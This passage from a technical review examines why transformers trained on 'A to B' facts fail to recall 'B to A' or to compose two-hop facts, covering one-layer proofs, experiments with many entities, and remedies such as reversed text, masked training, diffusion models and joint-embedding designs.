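| 200 | 35 | 15 | 85 |
| 800 | 140 | 60 | 340 |
| 2,000 | 350 | 150 | 850 |

The reversal curse appeared every time. The smallest version is weak evidence, because it had only one held-out question and four examples of the rule. The curse also appeared in models with 12 and 48 layers, with different ways of encoding word order, and with frozen embeddings.

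The number of embedding dimensions matters most for the theory because the bilinear theorems require many of them. Zhu and colleagues tested models with one layer and 20 dimensions, one layer and 768 dimensions, and 24 layers and 20 dimensions. All three failed on the reverse questions. Even with 20 dimensions, the embeddings of different entities were mostly close to orthogonal after training. So the condition behind the bilinear proof can hold approximately in models with far fewer dimensions than the proof requires.

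### Learning the rule from thousands of entities

Wang and Sun obtained the opposite result with standard transformers and ordinary cross-entropy training. They also gave each entity its own embedding, but they used six pairs of inverse relations and many more entities. Their models saw both directions of every fact about one group of 2,500 to 100,000 entities. For a second group, the models saw only one direction of each fact and were tested on the other.

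The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's ranking. A score of 1 means the correct answer always came first, and random guessing among thousands of entities would score close to 0. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.975. Even a one-layer transformer scored 0.823 with 2,500 entities in the first group and 0.964 with 100,000.

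These scores are somewhat optimistic because Wang and Sun report the checkpoint that scored best on the test questions, but that choice alone is very unlikely to raise a score from chance to above 0.8. The result shows that two-way examples can teach a standard transformer to reverse facts it has seen in only one direction.

The training data and the length of training are more likely explanations for the difference than depth, since one layer was enough for Wang and Sun while 48 layers weren't enough for Zhu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues used at most 350 two-way pairs and ran their main experiment for fewer than 20,000 updates, compared with 3 million for Wang and Sun. Each entity in Zhu and colleagues' data also belongs to a single fact, so a held-out entity that always came last never appeared in training as an input. With six relations, an entity can come first in some facts and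 last in others, which may help the model connect the entity's two roles. Nobody appears to have varied these factors one at a time between the two designs.

The proofs of Zhu and colleagues therefore explain why training on one sentence doesn't directly strengthen its reverse, but they don't rule out next-token training producing a model that reverses facts. If such training can teach a model the general rule, however, it is unclear why large language models still fail to reverse new facts after seeing vast numbers of facts stated in both directions.

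### The loss, the weights and the names

The choice of cross-entropy is less important than which token the model has to predict. Jeon and colleagues analyze masked training, which keeps the cross-entropy loss but hides tokens anywhere in a sentence and has the model restore them from the words on both sides. If Ann is hidden in "Ann → Ben", Ann becomes the target and Ben becomes part of the input. Jeon and colleagues prove that in a one-layer model a gradient step then raises the score that Ben gives to Ann by at least

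η a (1 − p(Ann)),

where a is the share of attention on Ben. With a learning rate of 1, half the attention on Ben and a probability of 0.2 for Ann, the score rises by at least 0.4. In next-token training on the same sentence, the corresponding rise is zero.

Experiments on four reversal benchmarks support the view that the two directions are separate links that each need their own training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models recalled facts in reverse only when training explicitly made the source entity (Ann in this example) a prediction target. Even in models that could recall facts in reverse, the two directions looked more like separate entries than one shared fact.

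A symmetric loss, which also rewards the reverse of every training sentence, would remove the asymmetry directly. Zhu and colleagues reject it because it would teach the model nonsense such as "tall is John". Applying the loss only to reversible facts would avoid this, but someone would first have to identify those facts and supply the inverse relation for each.

The result also depends on leaving the weights unconstrained. If Θ(i, j) had to equal Θ(j, i), each training step on (x, y) would raise the logit for x given y as much as the logit for y given x. The bilinear model would then have no reversal curse, but it would learn "tall is John" from "John is tall" as readily as it learned useful reversals.

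The one-layer transformer involves a further simplification. Its analysis treats each entry of Y as a separate number that training can change freely. In an actual transformer of this kind, the logit of Ben given Ann comes from both entities' embeddings and a shared matrix, W:

Y(Ann, Ben) = u_Benᵀ W u_Ann

A change to Ann's embedding therefore also affects the reverse logit, and if W were symmetric, the two logits would always be equal. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the two directions may be related in this way but call the correlation weak, citing the near-zero reverse logits in their GPT-2 experiment. The connection is even weaker in many large models because, as Wang and Sun note, most now use separate embeddings for input and output tokens.

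Finally, the proofs assume that each entity is a single token unrelated to any other, but real names often contain several tokens and share them with other names. Zhu and colleagues tested entities of two and three tokens, some of them shared between entities, and the models still failed on the reverse questions.

Overlap between names doesn't necessarily help a model learn the reverse link, because the overlap isn't specific to that link. Wang and Sun analyze two entities, *a* and *b*, whose names activate some of the same units in a network. A training step then moves the representation of *a* partly in the direction that would reduce the loss for *b*, and vice versa. The size of this interference depends on how much the activations overlap, even if the entities share nothing but similar names. Wang and Sun suspect that this interference is one reason why transformers that can learn reversal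 with a separate embedding for each entity fail to do so with ordinary names. The other reason they suspect is that a model represents an entity differently when reading its name than when predicting it, so a fact learned with the entity as the answer isn't available when the entity is the subject of the question.

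## Training methods that restore reverse recall

Training a model on "Ann → Ben" doesn't raise the score it gives Ann when prompted with Ben, which is the weight asymmetry that Zhu and colleagues describe. Several training methods compensate for this, and some let models answer almost every reverse question. Such a model might store the fact that Ann is Ben's parent once and retrieve it from either name. Or it might store two associations, one from Ann to Ben and one from Ben to Ann, each of which had to be trained separately.

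Either model would pass the usual tests. But a model that stores each fact as a single record could learn a new fact in one order and recall it in both, and correcting the fact would change both answers. A model with directed entries needs training on both directions of every fact, and correcting one direction may leave the other wrong.

### Reversed and shuffled text

Golovneva and colleagues train a model with the usual next-token loss on every passage twice, once as written and once backwards. In a backwards sentence about Tom Cruise's birth, his mother's name comes first, so the model has to predict "Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The backwards text works like a second language, which the model can recognize by its word order.

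Reversing the order of all the words also turns the mother's name into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which doesn't help much when a question gives the name in its normal order. So the researchers tried two other versions. One kept names intact, and the other cut the text into random segments and reversed only the order of the segments. They compared the versions on facts about entities with code-word names. They trained the model on every fact forwards and on half of the facts in reverse as well, then tested it on the reverse of the other half. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

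| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Every word reversed | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Names kept intact | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Segments of up to three words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.2 |
| Segments of up to five words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Another experiment, with 100,000 invented biographies, suggests that models trained this way store facts in a particular direction. Given all six details about a person, a model trained with names intact produced the full name 99.0% of the time, but the last name alone only 0.3% of the time. Reversing the order of all words, including those within names, had the opposite effect, with 99.3% for last names and 0.0% for full names. Each model could recall a name only when it started with the word that came first in training. Given only a birth date, neither model could produce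 the full name, because the name had always followed all six details in the reversed text.

The gains on real facts were smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and others on half of that text in both its original and reversed order, which took the same amount of computation. Given a celebrity's parent and ten attempts to name the child, the standard model succeeded 3.9% of the time and the best reverse-trained model 10.4%. Only 5% of that model's reversed text kept names intact, because finding names takes a lot of computation.

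The main drawback of reverse training is that the model is trained on half as much distinct text for the same computation. Across nine standard benchmarks, the standard model averaged 49.4% and the best reverse-trained model 48.8%. A standard model trained on a single pass through only the smaller body of text averaged 47.5%. Reverse training may therefore be worthwhile when text is scarcer than computing power.

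In *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) first tested whether models fail at reverse recall because they don't understand inverse relations. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion weights on sentences like "A's father is B" or "A's mother is B". The model scored 92% on "Whose child is A?", which uses the inverse relation but keeps the names in the trained order. It scored 7% on "B's child is whom?", which reverses the names.

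Written reasoning didn't help. The researchers gave the model worked examples that recalled a fact in the trained order, such as "C's father is D," and then reversed it. Accuracy on "Who is B's child?" went from 6.2% to 5.8%. This reasoning has to begin with the child's name, which the model can't recall.

Guo and colleagues use a second language model to divide each training sentence into meaningful units, such as names and phrases. They then train the main model on the units in their original order, reversed or shuffled, with equal probability. On the celebrity data, scores on reverse questions rose from below 10% to between 63% and 97%, depending on the wording of the training sentences and the question. On a set of question-and-answer pairs, reverse accuracy rose from 3% to 87%, while accuracy in the trained order fell from 100% to 90%. The best result with units of a fixed length was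 52%, so it seems to matter that the units are meaningful. The method doesn't train on more text than usual, but the second model has to process all the training text first.

Lampinen and colleagues instead relied on a model's ability to reverse a fact that is in its prompt. They put the training documents in the prompt, asked the model for rephrasings and inferences, and then fine-tuned it on the original documents together with the new text. Reverse accuracy on the invented celebrities rose from near zero to roughly the level the model reached with the facts in its prompt. This method keeps the training text grammatical, but generating the new text takes extra compute, and any false inferences become training data.

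All three methods produce text in which the source comes after the target, so they train the missing direction explicitly. Lv and colleagues object that such augmentation only encourages a model to memorize reversed data and doesn't improve its reasoning.

### Predicting words in any order

A different approach keeps the training text the same but changes which words the model has to predict. Lv and colleagues used GLM, a model that can learn either by next-token prediction or by filling in blanks with the words on both sides visible. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter version on facts about invented people, always with the name before the description. When they gave it the description and asked for the name, it scored 0% after next-token training and 88% after fill-in-the-blank training.

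They also adapted the method to Llama, which normally attends only to earlier words. During fine-tuning, they let it attend in both directions and hid a random 15% of the tokens for it to predict. About half the training steps still used next-token prediction, to preserve the model's ability to write. At test time, the model read from left to right again. Reverse accuracy rose from 0% to 68% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The method failed on facts trained with the description first. It made the correct description more probable, but the model rarely produced it.

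Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the reversal curse as one case of a more general problem. The probability of a two-token text can be calculated in either order:

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) p(x₁ | x₂)

The probability of a two-token text can be calculated as p(x₁)p(x₂ | x₁) or as p(x₂)p(x₁ | x₂). For true probabilities, the two products are equal. Next-token training fits only the first, so a model can fit it perfectly and still be wrong about p(x₁ | x₂). The tokens of a text of length D can be predicted in D! orders. A model has the factorization curse if the probability it gives a text depends on which order is used.

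One remedy is to hide a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all of them, and train the model to predict them from the rest. This trains the model to predict every part of a text from every other part. Ordinary masked training hides a fixed share, often 15%, which may rarely cover all of a long name. On a test with pairs of short token sequences, called keys and values, next-token training scored 100% in the trained order and 0% in reverse. In both directions, masking scored about 20% at a fixed rate and 100% at a random rate.

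A model could get these reversals right by learning only that a key and its value belong together. In a second test, Kitouni and colleagues therefore linked three entities in a chain, A to B to C, and asked what comes before or after B. A model that ignored direction couldn't choose between A and C. Models trained on text with the entities simply reversed had this problem, and 44% of their answers named the wrong neighbor. Marking the reversed text as reversed solved the problem, as did random-rate masking. So even a single record of a fact would have to include which entity plays which role.

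Training in any order can take much longer. On biographies of 10,000 invented people, a model trained with random-rate masking gave the correct full name from the birth date 68% of the time, compared with 0% for next-token training. But its accuracy in this direction kept improving long after it had learned to give the birth date from the name. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that the delay may occur because training too rarely presents the right combination of hidden and visible words.

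### Why masked diffusion models suffer less

A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in a row of blanks over several steps. It learns by restoring tokens hidden at random rates, much like the models of Kitouni and colleagues. Hiding Ann in "Ann → Ben" trains the model to recover her name from Ben's, but only when Ben is to the right of the blank. In the reverse question, "Ben ← ___", Ben is on the left. Jeon and colleagues ask why training on the first arrangement should help with the second.

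In their one-layer model, Ben adds the following to Ann's score at the blank:

a × Y(Ben, Ann)

Y(Ben, Ann) is how strongly Ben as an input supports Ann as an answer, and a is the share of the blank's attention that goes to Ben. Many current models use relative position encodings, in which position affects attention but not the information that attention retrieves. In these models, Y(Ben, Ann) is the same whether Ben is to the left or right of the blank. Training with Ben on the right raises Y(Ben, Ann), which can also help the model answer the reverse question as long as the blank still attends to Ben.

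To prove that the two arrangements help each other, Jeon and colleagues compare their gradients for the shared weights. The inner product of the gradients is

a₁a₂ Σ (p₁(v) − 1[v = Ann]) (p₂(v) − 1[v = Ann]), where the sum runs over every token v.

Here a₁ and a₂ are the attention shares in the two arrangements, p₁ and p₂ are the model's predictions, and 1[v = Ann] is 1 for Ann and 0 for every other token. Both brackets are negative for Ann and positive for any other token, so every term in the sum is positive. A small training step on these weights in the first arrangement therefore also lowers the loss in the second.

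The theory predicts that the position encoding affects how well a model reverses facts. Jeon and colleagues tested this by training one-layer models on pairs of letters in one order only. On sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with learned absolute encodings, which add position to the stored information. It was 43.1% with rotary encodings, which change the attention scores when two tokens swap places, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adds a term for distance. All three models scored above 98% in the trained order.

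These letter pairs have no relation that could hold in only one direction, so the experiment can't show whether a model would also reverse facts that shouldn't be reversed. Jeon and colleagues leave that question open. They also fine-tuned LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on parent-child pairs in one order. The probability of the correct answer to the reverse questions rose steadily but stayed below the probability for questions in the trained order.

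In the one-layer theory, each fact still has two directed entries. Hiding Ann trains Y(Ben, Ann), while hiding Ben trains Y(Ann, Ben), and the two need not be equal. The model can use either entry whether the known name comes before or after the blank, but to learn both, it must be trained to predict each name from the other.

### Evidence for separate entries

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internals of trained models for signs that forward and reverse recall share one stored fact. They compared ordinary next-token training with two forms of masked training. The first used BERT, an older model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. The second used Gemma 3, a next-token model with 4 billion weights. Each of its training examples was a copy of a sentence with blanks, followed by the complete sentence, and the loss counted only predictions in the complete sentence. For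 the simplest benchmark, they trained small transformers from scratch.

That benchmark had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, with 200 facts held out in the reverse direction. The second used comparisons of nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the third used the invented celebrities. The last column of the table gives the results when training never hid the source entity. All figures are reverse accuracy in percent.

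| Benchmark | Blanks only | Blanks, then full sentence | Source never hidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple reversal | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Both masked methods could also reverse facts on the fourth benchmark, the hierarchy of invented categories. Next-token training stayed near zero on all four benchmarks. BERT outscored the larger Gemma model, but the two differ in design and pretraining, so the masking method may not be the reason.

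In the simple benchmark, the researchers then varied which parts of the sentence they hid. With the next-token model, sometimes hiding the source was nearly enough for reversal to work. The model that only filled in blanks succeeded reliably only if training hid both the source and the target.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether these models had learned the direction of each fact or only that the two names go together. They put the target in the source's place but kept the original relation, as in "glon are more dangerous than ___". The models never answered "femp", so they had learned the direction.

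To test whether the two directions shared a representation, the researchers recorded the models' internal activity at the point where each had to answer. On average over 20 facts, the activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. The researchers also looked for a consistent difference between the two. For each fact, they subtracted the activity for the reverse question from that for the forward question, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between separate facts. In Gemma, the classifier couldn't distinguish a reversal from a change to an unrelated fact. In the model that only filled in blanks, it mainly confused reversals with changes to other facts about the same source.

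Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both methods probably store the two directions separately, but the probes are weaker evidence than that conclusion implies. When the model answers, one question requires Ben and the other requires Ann, so its activity could differ even if both answers came from one record. A linear classifier would also miss a nonlinear link between the two directions, as the researchers acknowledge.

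The zeros in the last column are also inconclusive. In another experiment, the researchers left the target visible in every training example, so the model never had to predict it. The model then couldn't produce the target even in the original order. A model that never has to predict a name in some position may be unable to produce it there, however it stores the fact. This matters in practice because developers often fine-tune chatbots with a loss on the answers alone, which may leave a model unable to recall information that appeared only in the questions.

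### One representation for each concept

Wang and Sun argue that reversed text and masked training only work around the underlying problem, because the model still doesn't learn the two directions as one piece of knowledge. They say a model represents an entity differently when reading its name than when predicting it, and they describe this mismatch as a failure of binding, meaning that the network doesn't connect different appearances of the same concept.

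Their alternative is based on the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, a design that predicts internal representations instead of words. The first part of the network turns an entity's name into a vector. The second part uses the vectors for an entity and a relation to predict the vector for the answer. The loss rewards predictions that are closer to the correct entity's vector than to those of other entities in the same training batch. Since the first part also produces the correct entity's vector, Ben has the same representation as an answer and as the subject of a question.

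A simple example shows how this could allow reversal. Suppose the model represents "is the parent of" by adding a fixed vector r. Learning that Ann is the parent of Ben then moves their vectors until Ben = Ann + r. If the model has learned from other families to subtract r for "is the child of", it gets Ann = Ben − r without further training. The fact would be stored in the relative position of the two vectors, so the model could recall it from either name. Wang and Sun don't show that their networks, which are more complicated, work this way.

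They repeated the experiment in which standard transformers had learned to reverse facts, with 50,000 entities trained in both directions, but gave each entity a two-token name instead of its own embedding. Standard transformers now scored 0.0% on reversing facts they had seen in only one direction. The new design reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.86 with one layer in each part of the network, but only 0.23 with three layers in the first part and 18 in the second.

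Wang and Sun attribute this decline to interference between entities with overlapping names. By default, each first or last name belonged to ten entities. When they raised this to 20, the scores of some deeper models fell almost to zero. Widening the network helped a little. Replacing its first part with a memory layer, which can store each name almost separately, helped much more. But a memory layer didn't help a standard transformer, so separate storage seems to help only once an entity has the same representation in both roles.

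With a memory layer, the same design could also draw some conclusions that depend on reversal. It could often learn that Z equals 8 from "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", while standard transformers failed. This task requires going from the value back to the variable.

The design isn't yet a practical remedy for language models. It requires researchers to know in advance where in the network each concept's representation forms. The memory layer also assumes that every name belongs to a single concept, and it would handle synonyms poorly. Wang and Sun tested it only on artificial facts, not on ordinary text.

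### Telling the two readings apart

Wang and Sun show that a model can reverse a fact without being trained to predict that fact's source from its target, provided it has seen other facts in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues found no such ability, but they tested masked training on standard transformers, so the two results are compatible. Wang and Sun report only how well their models answer, which doesn't show whether the models store one record per fact or store each fact in one direction and reverse it with a general rule.

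Correcting a fact would be a more direct test. Suppose a model can answer both "Ann →" and "Ben ←", and further training in the forward direction changes Ann's child from Ben to Cat. If the model has a single record of the fact, "Cat ←" should now give Ann, and "Ben ←" should not. If it has a separate record for each direction, "Ben ←" should still give Ann. Wang and Sun cite earlier work in which editing a fact in one direction failed to update the reverse, but there appears to be no published test of this kind on models whose reverse recall had been restored.

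Another test would be to apply the remedy to some facts, then teach the model new facts in one order only, by ordinary next-token training. Golovneva and colleagues came close to this when they taught invented facts to models pretrained on either ordinary or reversed text, but they also used reversed text, with names intact, to teach the new facts. Reverse accuracy was 78.3% after pretraining on reversed text and 85.0% after ordinary pretraining with the same amount of computation. Pretraining on a trillion tokens of reversed text therefore gave no clear advantage in reversing new facts, which is easier to explain if the model had learned many separate entries. Repeating the experiment with the new facts in forward order only would be more informative. It would also suit models trained on identity examples, which need no reversed facts.

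## Why training on A-to-B and B-to-C leaves A-to-C unlearned

The one-layer transformer that can't go from Ben back to Ann also can't go directly from Ann to Cat. Zhu and colleagues derive both failures from the same update rule, under which a training sentence changes only the scores for what comes after its first token. Training on "Ann → Ben" and "Ben → Cat" raises the score of Ben given Ann and that of Cat given Ben, but not that of Cat given Ann. They call this property of the weights intransitivity, in contrast to a transitive relation such as "is older than", where Ann must be older than Cat if Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cat.

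Zhu and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is necessary for one-layer transformers. The theorem holds for the model they analyze, but that model makes the same prediction after "Ann →" as after "Ann ⇒", so no training could have taught it to answer both correctly. Their experiment with a 24-layer network is therefore important separate evidence, because that network can make different predictions after the two prompts.

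### The training data and the theorem

The entities come in triples, such as Ann, Ben and Cat, and each entity belongs to only one triple. Some triples are complete, which means that the training set contains all three of their sentences. If Dan is the parent of Eve and Eve is the parent of Fay, these are:

Dan → Eve

Eve → Fay

Dan ⇒ Fay

For the other triples, the training set contains only the two direct links, here "Ann → Ben" and "Ben → Cat". The test is whether the model completes "Ann ⇒" with "Cat". The complete triples are supposed to show the model what ⇒ means.

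The assumptions and symbols are the same as in the reversal theorem, with M tokens in the vocabulary, N training sentences, learning rate η and t training steps. Theorem 7, the formal version of Theorem 4, covers every held-out triple. After enough steps,

p(Ben | Ann →) ≥ 1 − (M − 1) / (2(Mηt/N)^c)

p(Cat | Ben →) ≥ 1 − (M − 1) / (2(Mηt/N)^c)

p(Cat | Ann ⇒) ≤ 1/M

for some positive constant c. (The proof doesn't justify the 2 in the denominators, but the bounds hold without it.) With more training, the probabilities of the two direct links approach 1, while the probability of the direct answer never exceeds that of a uniform guess.

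The proof has four steps:

1. After a two-token prompt, the model's prediction depends on a single row of the score matrix Y, the row for the first token.
2. A training sentence changes only the row for its own first token. "Ann → Ben" is the only training sentence that starts with Ann, and "Ben → Cat" is the only one that starts with Ben. Each of these rows therefore has a single correct answer.
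3. By Lemma 2, Ben's entry in Ann's row keeps growing, while the other entries in that row fall and stay equal to one another. The same happens to Cat's entry in Ben's row, so the model learns both links.
4. After "Ann ⇒", the model reads Ann's row again. Cat is one of the M − 1 tokens that divide equally whatever probability Ben leaves.

The last step also gives an exact value for the direct answer:

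p(Cat | Ann ⇒) = (1 − p(Ben | Ann →)) / (M − 1)

This equals 1/M before training and falls as the model learns that Ben is Ann's child.

The proof of Lemma 2 assumes that each first token has only one correct answer, but Dan starts both "Dan → Eve" and "Dan ⇒ Fay". The theorem still holds because rows change independently and it does not cover complete triples.

### Ann, Ben and Cat after training

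In the five-token example, the tokens are now Ann, Ben, Cat, → and ⇒. All 25 entries of Y start at 0 and the learning rate is 1. After about 83 updates on each of the two sentences, Y is:

| First token | Ann | Ben | Cat | → | ⇒ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ann | −1.2 | +4.8 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Ben | −1.2 | −1.2 | +4.8 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| → | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
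| ⇒ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Ann's row, Ben's logit exceeds each of the others by 6, so his probability after "Ann →" is e^6 / (e^6 + 4), or about 0.990. The probability of Cat after "Ben →" is the same. If the model writes Ben first and then continues from Ben, it reaches Cat with a probability of 0.990 × 0.990, or about 0.98. If it has to answer "Ann ⇒" at once, Cat's probability is 1 / (e^6 + 4), or about 0.0025, which is roughly 1/400 of the probability when it writes Ben first.

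The gap opens early in training:

| Updates on each sentence | Each link | Cat after writing Ben | Cat directly |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.164 | 0.149 |
| 3 | 0.705 | 0.497 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.913 | 0.833 | 0.022 |
| 83 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.0025 |

Before training, a model is more likely to get from A to C by answering directly than by first stating B, because the direct answer takes one correct guess instead of two. A single update on each of the two training sentences is enough to make the route through B more likely.

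The probability of the direct answer falls below chance because the model has learned a different answer in the same row. Probabilities sum to 1, so making Ben more likely after Ann leaves less probability for the other tokens. In the reversal theorem, by contrast, training never changes the row for the entity in the reverse question, so the probability of the right answer stays exactly at chance.

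In a larger vocabulary, Cat's score hardly moves. Suppose there are 800 tokens and the model learns to give Ben a probability of 99% after "Ann →". Ben's score rises by about 11.3, while Cat's falls by only about 0.014. Even so, Cat's probability is about 0.00125%, a hundredth of the uniform probability.

The trained matrix does contain enough information to get from Ann to Cat. Multiplying Y by itself combines each link out of Ann with each link into Cat:

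(Y × Y)(Ann, Cat) = Σ Y(Ann, v) Y(v, Cat), where the sum runs over every token v.

The term for v = Ben is 4.8 × 4.8, and the total is about 24.5. The next highest entry in Ann's row of the product is −4.3, so Cat would be the top prediction by a wide margin. But the one-layer model never does this multiplication, because it looks up only one row each time it runs. When it writes Ben, it looks up Ann's row on one run and Ben's row on the next, so it follows both links.

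### Why the model can't tell → from ⇒

The one-layer model's prediction doesn't depend on the second token of the prompt. This caused no conflict in the reversal data, but it does in the two-hop data, where the model has to predict Eve after "Dan →" and Fay after "Dan ⇒". Because its predictions after the two prompts are always identical, the best it can do is give Eve and Fay a probability of 50% each, which leaves a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on each sentence. A different training algorithm or starting weights wouldn't help. The model therefore can't learn what ⇒ means, even from the triples that are supposed to teach it.

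The same limit is enough to explain the failure on Ann. Since the two prompts lead to the same prediction,

p(Cat | Ann ⇒) = p(Cat | Ann →) ≤ 1 − p(Ben | Ann →).

Once the model gives Ben a probability close to one after "Ann →", it must give Cat a probability close to zero after "Ann ⇒", regardless of how it learned the first link. When asked for Ann's grandchild, it will name her child instead.

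This argument doesn't involve gradient descent. The analysis of training also shows that the model learns the direct links and that Cat's probability never rises above 1/M during training. Zhu and colleagues contrast their training-based account with earlier work on what transformers can express. The contrast is justified for the reversal curse, because weights that answer all the reverse questions exist but gradient descent doesn't find them. For "Ann → Ben" and "Ann ⇒ Cat", no such weights exist in the one-layer model, so the failure is partly due to what the model can express.

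The limit comes from the assumption that the last input token attends only to earlier tokens. If the relation token also contributed, the logit of a token y after "Ann ⇒" would be W(Ann, y) + W(⇒, y). W(⇒, y) could then be higher for grandchildren in general, and the model could fit both of Dan's sentences. But it would still have no basis for ranking Cat above the other grandchildren, because the only training sentence that starts with Ann is about Ben. Weight intransitivity would therefore remain a problem, although Theorem 7 doesn't cover this model.

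The theorem shows that one particular kind of one-layer transformer can complete "Ann →" and "Ben →" when someone supplies these prompts in turn, but can't complete "Ann ⇒" directly. It also doesn't show that a model given "Ann ⇒" would break the question into two steps, so it doesn't describe a model that produces a chain of thought. Zhu and colleagues leave extending the proof to deeper transformers for future work.

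### Combined and separate weight matrices

The proof's other simplification, treating the entries of Y as separate numbers, can also affect what a model learns. Huang, Zhu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on the earlier theorems, tested a similar simplification in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025).

In one experiment, researchers trained one-layer models on facts about 80 subjects in 20 groups of four. The members of each group shared two facts, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The training data included the first fact for all 80 subjects but the second for only one member of each group. The researchers then tested whether the models could supply the second fact for the other 60.

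One model had separate output and value matrices, which determine how the tokens it attends to affect the scores, while the other had a single matrix in place of their product. The two models can represent exactly the same predictions, and both reached zero loss on the training data, but only the model with separate matrices reached zero loss on the test.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to which of the many solutions that fit the data gradient descent tends to find. With one combined matrix, it tends toward the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. Entries that aren't needed to fit any training sentence stay at zero, so the model learns nothing about the second fact for the remaining subjects. With two matrices, it tends toward a product with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. This favors rows that share a pattern, so the model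 gives subjects who live in the same city the same language.

Their theory puts numbers on this. On a scale where the correct answer to each training question leads every wrong answer by at least 1, the lead on a test question is at least

min(√(m_train/m_test), 1)

with separate matrices, under some regularity conditions. Here m_train and m_test are the numbers of training and test subjects in each group. With one training subject and three test subjects, the lead is at least 0.58. With a combined matrix, the correct answer has no lead over the other possible second facts.

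A similar effect could occur in the family example if Ben had another parent, Abe. If the training text included "Abe → Ben" and "Abe ⇒ Cat", a model with separate matrices might infer that Cat is also Ann's grandchild, because Abe and Ann have the same child. This would be a shortcut rather than latent composition, because the model would not have used "Ben → Cat". No two entities share a child in Zhu and colleagues' data, so a model trained on it couldn't take this shortcut. Huang and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with the earlier work but advise caution about using combined matrices to analyze training.

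*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) proves that composition can fail without either simplification. Its one-layer model has separate matrices, and the model's output depends on the relation tokens as well as the entity. When the model is trained only on one-hop facts, gradient descent favors a solution that ranks a wrong answer above the right one on every two-hop question. Weight intransitivity can therefore arise even in a model that uses its second token.

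### The same test in a 24-layer network

Zhu and colleagues also trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture on triples. They used the same settings as in their reversal experiment, including 24 layers and 800 tokens in the main version. Of 200 triples, 140 were complete and 60 lacked the sentence with ⇒, which gave 540 training sentences and 60 held-out questions.

The deeper networks, which could distinguish the two relations, learned the training sentences almost perfectly. The one-layer model could not have done so because 280 of the 540 sentences form conflicting pairs such as "Dan → Eve" and "Dan ⇒ Fay". Its average loss on those sentences is at least 0.69, so its loss over the whole training set can't fall below about 0.36.

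On the held-out questions, the networks did no better than a uniform guess, which would give a loss of ln 800, or about 6.7. Training on these data didn't lead the networks to perform the two lookups, although 24 layers should leave ample room for them. The limit of the one-layer model can't explain this failure.

The reported measure is average loss rather than accuracy, so it doesn't rule out a few correct answers. If a network gave the right answer a probability of 50% on a tenth of the questions and 0.01% on the rest, its average loss would be about 8.4, which is worse than guessing, despite its progress on some questions.

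To look for direct links, Zhu and colleagues again recorded the logits that followed a single entity. For the held-out triples, the logits were large from A to B and from B to C, but close to zero from A to C. This pattern, which weight intransitivity predicts, makes a hidden set of memorized A-to-C links unlikely. It is weaker evidence about composition, because the input contained no relation token. A deep network might look up Ben and then Cat only after reading ⇒, in which case its logits after Ann alone would not show this ability.

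Zhu and colleagues got the same result when they varied the depth, vocabulary and other settings as they had in the reversal experiment.

In all these versions, each entity belongs to only one triple, which may make the task harder. The correct answer to a held-out question therefore never follows ⇒ in training. For example, Cat appears only after "Ben →". A network can reduce its training loss by learning that only the 140 grandchildren from the complete triples follow ⇒, which makes every correct answer to the held-out questions less likely. It can then memorize which of the 140 goes with which grandparent, and the loss doesn't favor a rule that works for new families.

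Transformers have learned to compose facts in other experiments. Those described in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) composed facts from an artificial knowledge graph by retrieving the bridge entity in their lower layers and the answer in their upper layers. The failure in the GPT-2 experiment therefore can't be a general property of transformers with many layers.

### Reaching Cat without Ben

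The theorem applies when the two links appear in separate training sentences. Zhu and colleagues note that a model may learn to go directly from A to C if a single training sequence contains both links. Their update rule shows how this could happen with the sequence "Ann → Ben → Cat".

When the model predicts Cat at the end of this sequence, it can attend to Ann, the first arrow and Ben. Suppose it divides its attention equally among them. The model rescales the result to a length of 1, so each token has a weight of 1/√3, or about 0.58. Starting from zero weights, with a vocabulary of five tokens and a learning rate of 1, training on this prediction raises Y(Ann, Cat), the score of Cat given Ann, by 0.58 × 0.8, or about 0.46. If training also counts the earlier prediction of Ben, that lowers the score by 0.2, for a net increase of about 0.26.

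The model has now learned a direct association between Ann and Cat. It can use this shortcut to reach the right answer without looking up Ben, much as it could use a memorized link between *Imagine* and Yoko Ono.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that a network could answer held-out questions when the names in a triple shared a token. Each name had two tokens, one for the entity's place in the triple and one label common to all three members, as in A7, B7 and C7. After training on "A7 → B7", "B7 → C7" and other triples in full, the network could answer "A7 ⇒" with C7.

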